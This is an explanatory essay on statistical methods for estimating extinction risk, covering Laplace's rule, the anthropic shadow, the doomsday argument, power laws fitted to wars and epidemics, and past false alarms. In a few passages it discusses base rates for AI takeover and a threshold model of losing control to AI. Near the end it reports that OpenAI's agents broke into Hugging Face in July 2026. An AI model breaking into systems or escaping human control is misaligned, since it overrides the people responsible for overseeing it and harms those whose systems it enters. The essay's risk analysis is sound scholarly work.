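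Suppose the chance of extinction, μ, is the same every year. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, which is unlikely but not absurd. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, those limits come to about 0.7 and 0.1 percent.

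Counting from an earlier starting date lowers the upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. A Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old may be an early modern human, and counting from that date lowers the "probable" limit to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

These calculations measure how badly a given extinction rate fits the record. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one, but the other evidence also suggests a low one. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals implies that a typical species lasts about 550,000 years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, as often as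 every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they don't seem to end species. The worst of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, was once thought to have nearly wiped out humanity. Archaeologists have since found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports that a near-extinction now looks unlikely.

The method works even if the yearly risk varies, because the same calculation limits the average. The important assumption is that natural dangers are no worse now than they were for early humans. Many are probably milder, because there are more people, spread over more of the world, with better tools. A few may be worse. Air travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Even so, given humanity's survival record, anyone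 who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern conditions made the danger at least 14 times worse.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves point out that the limit doesn't apply to new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 of those 200,000 years, so early humans' survival is little evidence of how dangerous these weapons are.

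### What 81 years can show

After n years without an event, Laplace's rule gives the chance of at least one in the next m years as m/(n + m + 1). The rule assumes that the yearly chance never changes and that, before anyone looks at the record, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. On those assumptions, the chance of n event-free years is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m event-free years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n event-free years are followed by m more, and subtracting that from one gives the rule.

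The year 2100 is 74 years away. If the record covers humanity's 200,000 years of survival, the rule gives a chance of extinction by then of 74/200,075, or about 0.04 percent. If the record starts with the first nuclear test, in 1945, the chance is 74/156, or about 47 percent.

The second figure reflects an uninformative prior and almost no data, so it is not an estimate of the risk. With no record of survival (n = 0), the rule gives a 99 percent chance of extinction within 74 years. The starting assumption was already close to certain extinction, and 81 years of survival have only lowered the chance to about even.

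Other priors, applied to the same 81 years, give very different answers. A common alternative to Laplace's, which puts more weight on yearly chances near 0 and 100 percent, gives 28 percent. Someone who was sure from the start that the yearly chance was between zero and 1 in 1,000, and thought every value in that range equally likely, would get 3.6 percent, almost exactly what they would have estimated in 1945.

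If the yearly chance of extinction had been 5 percent, humanity would have had less than a 2 percent chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year, 92 percent. Humanity's survival therefore counts heavily against 5 percent but favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one. Yet the chance of extinction by 2100 is 7 percent at the lower of those two rates and slightly more than even at the higher. A technology that nobody has built yet has no record, so the estimate of its risk stays at whatever was assumed beforehand.

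### Which record to use

Another approach is to estimate the risk from comparable cases. AI, like a house, belongs to many reference classes, and for AI the choice of class greatly affects the estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of possible base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman AI, an exercise he calls rough and non-academic. These are some of his figures for a fifty-year period.

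| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Inventions are perhaps the most natural class, but somebody has to decide which ones to count. Freitas-Groff uses the same alternative prior as above. With no extinctions so far, it gives the next threatening invention a 4.5 percent chance of ending humanity if there have been ten such inventions, and a 0.5 percent chance if there have been a hundred. The estimate therefore depends on whether inventions like gunpowder and the steam engine are on the list, and there is no fact of the matter about which ones would have seemed threatening.

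The same problem is clearer with weapons. People have invented thousands of them and survived them all, so Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one kills everyone well under 0.1 percent. But nearly all of those weapons were things like spears and guns, which could never have killed everyone. If the class includes only weapons that might destroy whole countries, it may have just two members, nuclear and biological weapons, and the same rule puts the chance at 25 percent. Neither estimate is very reliable. Someone also normally has to decide to use a weapon, which is why deterrence can work, whereas a pathogen can escape and an AI agent can act without anyone deciding that it should. Estimates could also start from the records of wars and pandemics, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the deaths.

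The most alarming class is species displaced by more capable ones, especially the large animals that vanished soon after humans reached their part of the world. People who fear AI often use this analogy, with humans as the animals. AI Impacts, a research group, lists several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic. And humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to their ability to communicate and to store what they learn. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also questions the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. But the point about communication can also support the fear of AI, since AI systems can copy what they know to each other much faster than people can teach.

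Ord's comparison with typical mammals gives a far lower extinction risk, roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. But some of humanity's closest relatives probably died out because of competition from our ancestors. A low average across all mammals is therefore weak evidence that a species is safe when it has just met such a competitor.

Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can always respond with another reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that the method at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His own estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimates that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to humans, so by his figures a large loss of control is much more likely than extinction.

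Narrowing a range that wide requires an argument about causes. Someone who favours the comparison with displaced species has to explain why those animals died and whether the same thing could happen to people. If they died because hunters could plan and cooperate in ways the animals couldn't match, the comparison is relevant to AI agents that can out-plan people and seek something people have. It is much less relevant to a system that answers questions and has no aims of its own. Someone who favours the comparison with past inventions has to explain what kept those inventions from being fatal and whether it would work again. Most of the disagreement is about how far to move from the base rate.

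### The anthropic shadow

The reasoning above does not account for the fact that only survivors can examine the record. Nobody could ever have looked back and found that humanity had died out. Some researchers think this bias, known as an observation selection effect, makes the past look safer than it was.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the part of history that no observer could find in their own past. Their main example is an eruption on the scale of Toba. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in any million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Over a million years, 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth would have an eruption, and 50 of those would keep their inhabitants. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in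 their past. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their own records. The gap is larger for deadlier events, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, by Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), uses evidence that this bias doesn't affect, such as the survival of the solar system's other planets. If black holes or lumps of exotic matter often destroyed planets, some of Earth's neighbours should be gone, but none are. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

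Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often events that sterilise space occur. Many habitable planets formed earlier than Earth. If such events were common, nearly all observers would live on those early planets, since later ones would seldom have lasted long enough to produce any. Earth's late formation therefore suggests that the events are rare. Using a model of when planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that they happen at most about once in a billion years.

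Tegmark and Bostrom's result covers one kind of technology, particle accelerators. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and physicists estimated that any dangerous ones happen in nature at least a thousand times as often as in an accelerator. On that basis, the yearly risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. There has been no similar natural test of nuclear arsenals or engineered microbes, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude both.

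Later critics doubt that the bias exists. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from the fact that none died young. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. What humanity's survival shows depends on which study it resembles.

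Suppose a planet is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50 percent chance of a fatal eruption in each era, or safer, with a 10 percent chance. A Martian sees the planet survive an era. A dangerous planet had a 50 percent chance of surviving and a safer one had a 90 percent chance, so her credence that the planet is dangerous should fall from 50 to 36 percent. Nobody disputes that survival is evidence of safety for her, but people disagree about whether it is for someone who lives on the planet and would not have been alive to observe a fatal eruption. On the strongest version of the anthropic shadow, he learns nothing from surviving and should stay at 50 percent. Thomas thinks he should agree with the Martian, because they know all the same facts about the planet and differ only in which person each of them is.

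The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is right, but it starts from a known chance of an eruption and works out what survivors will see. A geologist has the opposite problem, since she knows how many eruptions there were and wants to know the chance. Once she has counted them, the fact that none was fatal is evidence about how deadly eruptions are, but not further evidence about how often they happen. Thomas describes this as two effects that cancel: survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but survival is also more likely where the true rate is low.

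In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) had made much the same point with an example in which nobody dies. On his imaginary planet, each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, but they would be wrong to adjust their estimate for this. He also imagines picking one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and surviving a shot aimed at yourself. Surviving is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you should keep it for the next round. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

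The argument isn't quite settled, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling rule, people should treat themselves as a random pick from the observers in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication rule, they should also consider worlds with more observers more likely in the first place. In the planet example, both rules give the Martian's answer. In a forum thread that Rose (2024) started under the same title as Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked out what happens with two such planets. Self-indication still gives 36 percent, but self-sampling gives 38.5 percent, so a small shadow effect returns. Finnveden doubts that any significant shadow is real. Crisford finds that the full effect appears only if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their own planet's history,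 and it is hard to say what "the same stage" would mean for aliens.

The limit on natural extinction holds up whether or not the anthropic shadow is a real bias. Thomas thinks no correction for it is needed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for it by testing several models of how long a species needs to develop before it can study its own past. If that development depends partly on chance, the bias at most doubles their limits in the simplest model. The limits fail only if early development was almost impossible, so that any species able to study its past must already have been lucky for nearly 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe.

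The dispute matters more for arguments that use the shadow to show that Earth is fragile. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, that only luck has delayed it, and that quite small human actions could set it off. He applies this to runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, the long past without such a catastrophe is evidence against that kind of hidden danger, and anyone who claims that Earth is fragile needs support from climate science.

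### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses the number of people born so far to predict extinction. About 100 billion humans have been born. If 100 trillion eventually live, everyone alive today would be among the first 0.1 percent, and nobody has a particular reason to think they were born that early. According to the argument, the total is therefore probably much smaller.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, turns this into a forecast. If r people have been born so far, his formula gives the chance that fewer than B more will be born as B/(B + r). The formula therefore gives an even chance that future births will outnumber past ones, which would take about 700 years at the recent rate of about 140 million births a year. Simpson puts the risk of extinction this century at about 0.2 percent a year, and the chance that humanity won't survive the century at 13 percent.

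The usual objection relies on self-indication, the assumption that a person is more likely to exist if the total population is larger. Suppose humanity will number either 200 billion or 200 trillion in total, and that both are equally likely at the start. A random member of the smaller population is 1,000 times as likely to be the 100-billionth person born. But under self-indication, a person is also 1,000 times as likely to exist if the population is the larger one. The two factors cancel, so a person's place in the order of births is no evidence of how many people will follow. Simpson replies that a universe can hold many observers by having many small civilisations, so favouring universes with more observers gives no reason to expect a long future for this civilisation.

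That reply requires people to count themselves in the same class as any observers on other planets. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because its conclusion depends on a particular, very inclusive reference class, which a reasonable person need not accept. The argument also leaves out what could actually kill people, so with the same number of births, its conclusion would be the same if nobody had ever split the atom. When only a billion people had lived, it would have implied even odds that fewer than a billion more would follow. Simpson accepts that such early people would have been wrong, because a method that works for most people must fail for a few. But nobody today can tell whether they are among those few.

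### Nuclear near misses

A record with no catastrophes contains very little information, so researchers also study near misses. There have been several involving nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The best-known case is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use to argue that human-caused risks are probably larger than natural ones. They take the lower of Kennedy's estimates of the chance of nuclear war, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. This puts the risk of extinction in 1962 at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

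The weak point is the assumption that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity. If only one in a million would, the risk for 1962 falls below even the lowest proposed limit on the natural risk. Near misses cannot show which figure is right, because they are evidence only about how easily a war might start.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is open to more than one reading, even as evidence about the chance of war. If there had been ten crises, each with the one in three chance of war that Kennedy saw in the Cuban missile crisis, the chance of getting through all ten without a war would have been less than 2 percent. At one in ten each time, it would have been 35 percent. The peace is therefore evidence that most alarms were less dangerous than they seemed, perhaps because there were other safeguards behind the one that failed, but it is compatible with one or two of them having been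 very dangerous.

The anthropic shadow hardly affects the evidence about nuclear war, even for those who believe in it, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who would know that there had been a war. But people can't count the near misses properly, because governments keep many of them secret and there is no agreed point at which a false alarm becomes a near miss.

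## What smaller disasters show about the largest

Laplace's rule uses only the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. The history of smaller disasters contains more information, because historians have estimated the death tolls of thousands of wars and epidemics. If those death tolls follow a regular pattern, researchers can extend it to disasters larger than any on record, much as engineers use decades of ordinary floods to design a dam for a flood that comes once in a thousand years. To estimate the risk of extinction, they have to extend the pattern a long way. The Second World War was the deadliest war in history, killing about 73 million people by one estimate, but that was only about 3 percent of the people then alive.

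### Heavy tails

Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, so nobody is twice as tall as the average. Deaths in wars and epidemics have a heavy tail, which means extreme events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines an America where heights have a heavy tail but the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Somebody measuring people at random would mostly find tiny people and might conclude that giants don't exist.

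His imaginary heights follow a power law, the heavy-tailed pattern that researchers most often fit to wars. Under a power law, the share of events larger than x is (x/x_min)^(−α), where x_min is the size at which the pattern begins. Each tenfold increase in x divides that share by 10^α, which is about 3 if α is 0.5 and about 32 if α is 1.5, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of any real sample depends mostly on its few largest events.

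Suppose that two wars a century each kill at least 10 million people. A war that killed 8 billion would be 800 times as large, so the expected number of such wars per century is 2 × 800^(−α).

| α | Expected wars per century that kill 8 billion | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 1,400 years |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 40,000 years |
| 1.5 | 0.00009 | 1.1 million years |

All three rows start from the same two wars, but the answers differ by a factor of 800. Researchers can estimate α from past wars, but they have no data on whether the same α applies to a war hundreds of times larger.

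### Wars

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law with an α of about 0.53 fits the 51 largest, each of which had at least 7,061 battle deaths. (He gives the exponent as 1.53 because he describes the probability of each size rather than the share of wars above that size.) If wars keep starting at the same rate and following the same pattern, the chance of at least one war in a century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million, not counting civilians) is 43 percent.

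Counts of wars can't yet show whether the world has become more peaceful since 1945, as many people think. Ten large wars, which Clauset defines as those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. But when he simulated history with no change in the underlying risk, most runs included a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the second period. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from luck. There are other reasons to think the risk has fallen, such as alliances and trade, but their effect isn't yet visible in these numbers.

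Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the year 1 and counted civilian deaths. Their results correspond to an α of about 0.67. On average, 133 years passed between conflicts that killed at least 10 million people, or 52 years when they scaled each death toll to today's population. Cirillo therefore writes in his section of *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". Old death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated their analysis 100,000 times, each time removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of the runs.

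The evidence for a heavy tail is good within the range of wars that people have fought, but estimates beyond that range are much less reliable. Clauset calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5 percent chance of a wait under 400 years and a 95 percent chance of one under 11,000. He told Nautilus, in *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He did the calculation partly to test whether the pattern of the past 200 years could have held throughout history, and concluded that it could not.

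*Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the data on past wars are compatible with very different chances of extinction. It cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose power law gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths, or about 1.5 percent a century if there are 50 wars in that time. The post then fits 111 kinds of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, which is only about 20 years, 12 of them during the two world wars. By its measure, 102 of the curves fit the data almost perfectly, yet their yearly chances of extinction range from zero to 15.7 percent. The power law gives about 1 in 8,000 a year, while a more flexible version of it, which can bend downwards, gives exactly zero.

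The post's preferred estimate is about 6 in 100 trillion a year. Clauset, who commented on a draft, objected that the post's measure of fit is poorly suited to heavy-tailed data, and that calculations like these "are fun, but they are not science". Better statistics would rule out some of the 102 curves, but any estimate would still depend on the same record of wars.

### Epidemics and biological attack

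Epidemics have a similar tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured the intensity of each, meaning the share of the world's population it killed per year. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had begun to cut many of them short. They estimate α at 0.71. If epidemics keep appearing at the rate they have since 2000, one as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about every 879 years, and one as intense as Covid about every 129 years.

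Those are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally published waiting times of 400 years for the influenza and 59 for Covid. The correction more than doubled the waiting times but left α, and so the shape of the tail, unchanged. Earlier in 2021, Marani and colleagues had told a conference that a pandemic killing most of humanity should come at least once every 12,000 years on average. That figure predates the correction and is for an epidemic roughly a hundred times as intense as the worst in their data.

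Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolate as far as extinction, using a method they call "naive power law extrapolation". Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had put α at about 0.5. If the power law starts at one death, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. They assume one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society breaks down. This gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. For biological warfare, they use an α of 0.41, one new war every two years and a one in ten chance that biological weapons are responsible for the deaths in the most extreme wars. With the same one in ten chance of eventual extinction, the yearly risk is 5 in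 10 million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate a long way from their data. One report they use lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anybody, and they killed five people. Over a range from one death to 5 billion, a small error in α has a large effect. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimated risk from terrorism would be nine times lower. No data support the final step, from 5 billion deaths to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge this and offer their numbers only as rough guesses for comparing very different kinds of risk.

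They also estimated the risk without using a power law. They took published estimates of how often research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. This gave a yearly risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million. But estimates of how likely laboratories are to cause a pandemic also vary widely. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published risk estimates, describes two assessments of this danger that used the same simple model but produced results that differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

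### Limits on the size of disasters

A power law has no upper limit, but a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore convert death tolls to a stretched scale on which the world population corresponds to infinity. They fit the curve there and convert the results back, so that no death toll exceeds the world population and the average is finite. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people in today's population, the average is about 37 million deaths, twice the average in the historical record. The record's average is lower because it doesn't include the rare, much larger conflicts that the curve allows for. The adjusted curve is still fitted to wars that killed a small part of humanity.

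Killing the last survivors is also harder than killing the first few billion people, and an ordinary power law doesn't reflect this. With an α of 0.5, more than 99 percent of disasters that killed at least 7.9 billion people would kill 8 billion. But the last 100 million would include people on remote islands, people with unusual immunity and people who had foreseen the disaster and hidden. An army that had lost most of its soldiers and factories could hardly find and kill them.

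Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several obstacles to a pathogen killing everyone. It would have to reach isolated populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape detection and treatment. Evolution may also make it less deadly, since a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. But they also point to Native American peoples who met several European diseases at once without immunity. The Massachusett lost 86 percent of their population and the Western Abenaki 98 percent. So disease can come much closer to killing everyone than the usual history of pandemics suggests. A loss of 98 percent today would still leave 160 million people, more than enough to continue the species if they could feed themselves.

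Whatever makes small disasters grow may also stop working at larger sizes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studies how annual battle deaths change over the course of a war. Each further year has about a 10 percent chance of doubling the fighting and a 1 percent chance of increasing it tenfold or more. These changes multiply, so a war that begins small can become enormous, and simulated wars that grow this way match the sizes of real ones well. But civil wars tend to shrink once they kill more than about 500 people a year, perhaps because a single country has a limited number of people who can fight and rebels cannot raise taxes and armies as a state can.

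Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, but they had yearly figures for only 22 of these wars, so they could easily have missed a limit that applies only to the very largest. No war has yet drawn in every major country. One that did might behave more like a civil war, since no new countries would be left to join.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* makes a more general objection, aimed mainly at people who put the risk from AI at a few percent. It says they wrongly treat smaller disasters as proof that a vastly larger one must have at least a 1 percent chance. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach zero instead, just as the chance of 40 heads in a row is less than one in a trillion. The paper is right that precedents don't guarantee a minimum probability, but coin tosses are a poor model for wars and epidemics.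 Each toss is independent of the last, while fighting leads to more fighting and each infected person can infect others.

### When the past is too reassuring

These objections suggest that extrapolation overestimates the risk of extinction. But it can also underestimate the risk, because a new technology can cause harm in a way that nothing in the record could. No one could have predicted the 15-megaton test at Bikini in 1954 from a list of every explosion before 1945. Cirillo and Taleb similarly argue that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war today could spread everywhere and involve weapons able to kill everyone.

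Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their estimates, which are based on history, leave out "the primary source of future risk", which is technology that could let many more people make advanced biological weapons. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 this century, is more than 200 times their figure for terrorism. He also includes accidents and wars, but much of the difference comes from his expectations about future biotechnology, and past death tolls can't show whether those are right. Technology could also lower the risk. With better vaccines and faster detection of new diseases, the epidemics of 1600 to 1945 would overstate the danger.

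The record of wars gives some reason to doubt that new weapons always make extremely deadly wars more likely. Between 1823 and 2003, armies went from muskets to nuclear missiles and the world's population grew several times over, yet Clauset detected no change in how often wars of a given size occurred. He calls this a profound mystery. It is weak evidence about the most destructive weapons, though, because no war in his data involved a nuclear exchange. The data also include so few large wars that his tests could miss a moderate change in either direction.

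### Why superintelligence fits badly

Extrapolation requires a long series of events of the same kind, with sizes measured on one scale and causes that stay roughly the same. No such series exists for superintelligence. Beard and colleagues note that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has used past AI failures to predict future ones, but gave no probability. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died, so the incident can't be placed on a scale of deaths. A researcher could instead count the agents involved or the money lost, but nobody knows how to convert either into deaths. AI systems also change so quickly that failures from three years ago came from very different systems.

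A power law also applies only if disasters of every intermediate size can happen, which may not be true of losing control of AI. An AI system too weak to overpower humanity might do little damage before people shut it down, while one strong enough might meet no further obstacle. Similarly, a prison's long record of single escapes would not show how many prisoners would get out if one of them stole the master key. If AI improves gradually, intermediate disasters may come first, and researchers could then begin to study how their sizes vary. The absence of such disasters so far is consistent with both a small danger and one that begins only above some level of AI ability.

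Misuse is a partial exception. If someone used AI to design a virus, the number of deaths would depend on many of the same things as in other epidemics, such as how the virus spreads and how quickly people respond. Data from past epidemics would therefore be of some use, although AI could make attacks more frequent and the viruses worse than any in nature.

### What the record can rule out

Extrapolation is most useful for disasters only somewhat larger than those in the record. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, Braumoeller estimated that if there are 50 wars in the next hundred years, there is about a 13 percent chance that at least one will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle. Such a war would mean at least 70 million battle deaths. Someone who thinks the pattern overstates the danger might reasonably say 3 percent, but a figure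 close to zero is much harder to defend.

Suppose a war as deadly as the Second World War comes once in two centuries on average, and someone puts the chance of one ten times as deadly at one in a million per century. Both can be true only if the tail exponent α jumps from around 0.6 to nearly 6 just beyond the largest war on record. That could happen, for example if nuclear deterrence reliably stops wars before they reach that size, but anyone confident of it needs a good argument that the limit lies exactly there.

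The same reasoning does not set a minimum for the risk of extinction, because there are good reasons to expect a limit on how many people a disaster could kill, somewhere between hundreds of millions and everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in ten attacks that kill 5 billion people would lead to extinction. If the true figure is one in 1,000, their estimate is a hundred times too high. No recorded war, epidemic or attack was large enough to show which figure is closer to the truth.

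## How often alarms and reassurances have been wrong

A 1960 paper in *Science* named Friday 13 November 2026 as doomsday. The day passed without incident, and many people treat failures like this one as a reason to dismiss today's warnings too. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay on the fear of a machine takeover, agrees that it would be sensible to discount present fears if every generation had expected the end of the world for reasons that looked good at the time. But fewer generations did so than people suppose, and experts have also been wrong when they said there was nothing to worry about.

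### Four alarms

| Alarm | What people feared | Was it extinction? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth, 1960s | Famine and overcrowding | Not as a serious forecast | Growth slowed and harvests rose |
| Ozone loss, 1970s and 1980s | Skin cancer and damaged crops | No | Governments phased out the chemicals |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology, 1986 | Tiny machines that consume all life | Yes | Nobody has built one |
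| Year 2000 computer bug, 1990s | Failing banks, power grids and aircraft | No, but some expected society to collapse | Programmers repaired the software |

*Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, was partly a joke. It fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population, and the curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Each doubling takes half the time left before that date, so the population should have doubled in about 33 years from 1960 and in about five from 2016. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the curve matched the real population until the 1990s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's fine print gives a margin of five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction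 misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to stop the growth. When the paper came out, Time reported that he didn't really believe the literal forecast.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul and Anne Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they were badly wrong. Nielsen credits birth control, the growth of cities, and better production and distribution of food with preventing this. Governments and foundations paid for some of these changes because they were alarmed, but people would have moved to the cities anyway. The alarm also did harm. India sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure.

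The ozone alarm was correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen rates the danger from these gases as "serious, but not civilization-threatening".

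The year 2000 bug was also real, since many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. *On AI Doom* cites estimates that organisations spent $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, without which many systems would have failed. But countries that spent much less also had few failures. They benefited from other people's repairs to shared software, but some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted. Books like *The Millennium Meltdown* overstated how dangerous the bug would have been even without repairs.

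Nanotechnology is the only one of the four whose predicted danger, taken literally, was the end of all life. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves from ordinary matter might spread out of control and reduce the living world to dust, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". By 2004 he was arguing that manufacturers would not need such machines. Nobody has built one or shown that it would be impossible, so the warning has neither come true nor been proved wrong.

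Some people have predicted extinction by a particular date. According to Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026), the ecologist Guy McPherson said in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity no later than 2026. That deadline is less than a month away, and few climate scientists ever agreed with him. According to *On AI Doom*, nuclear war is the only past fear of extinction that worried experts for years, as AI does now. When biologists became anxious about splicing DNA in 1974, by contrast, they stopped some of their experiments, agreed on containment rules the next year and went back to work. Nuclear war has not ended humanity, but the fear of it can hardly be counted as a false alarm.

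### From one false alarm to the next

In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects to treating failed predictions on other subjects as evidence about AI. His main example is an argument he saw online that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He thinks this is no better than arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

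A kinder reading is that the coffee story should remind people of many other needless panics. Alexander replies that they could just as easily remember dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use past false alarms against a new warning, someone would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. A false alarm picked at random from all past warnings would be slight evidence, but a person who goes looking for one will always find one, so that example should change nobody's mind. In a 2023 debate the computer scientist Yann LeCun mentioned Socrates's distrust of writing and an old belief that nobody could breathe on a train going at 50 kilometres an hour. Writing and trains are still in use because they turned out well. A list of such examples would leave out passenger airships, because the people who thought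 them dangerous were right.

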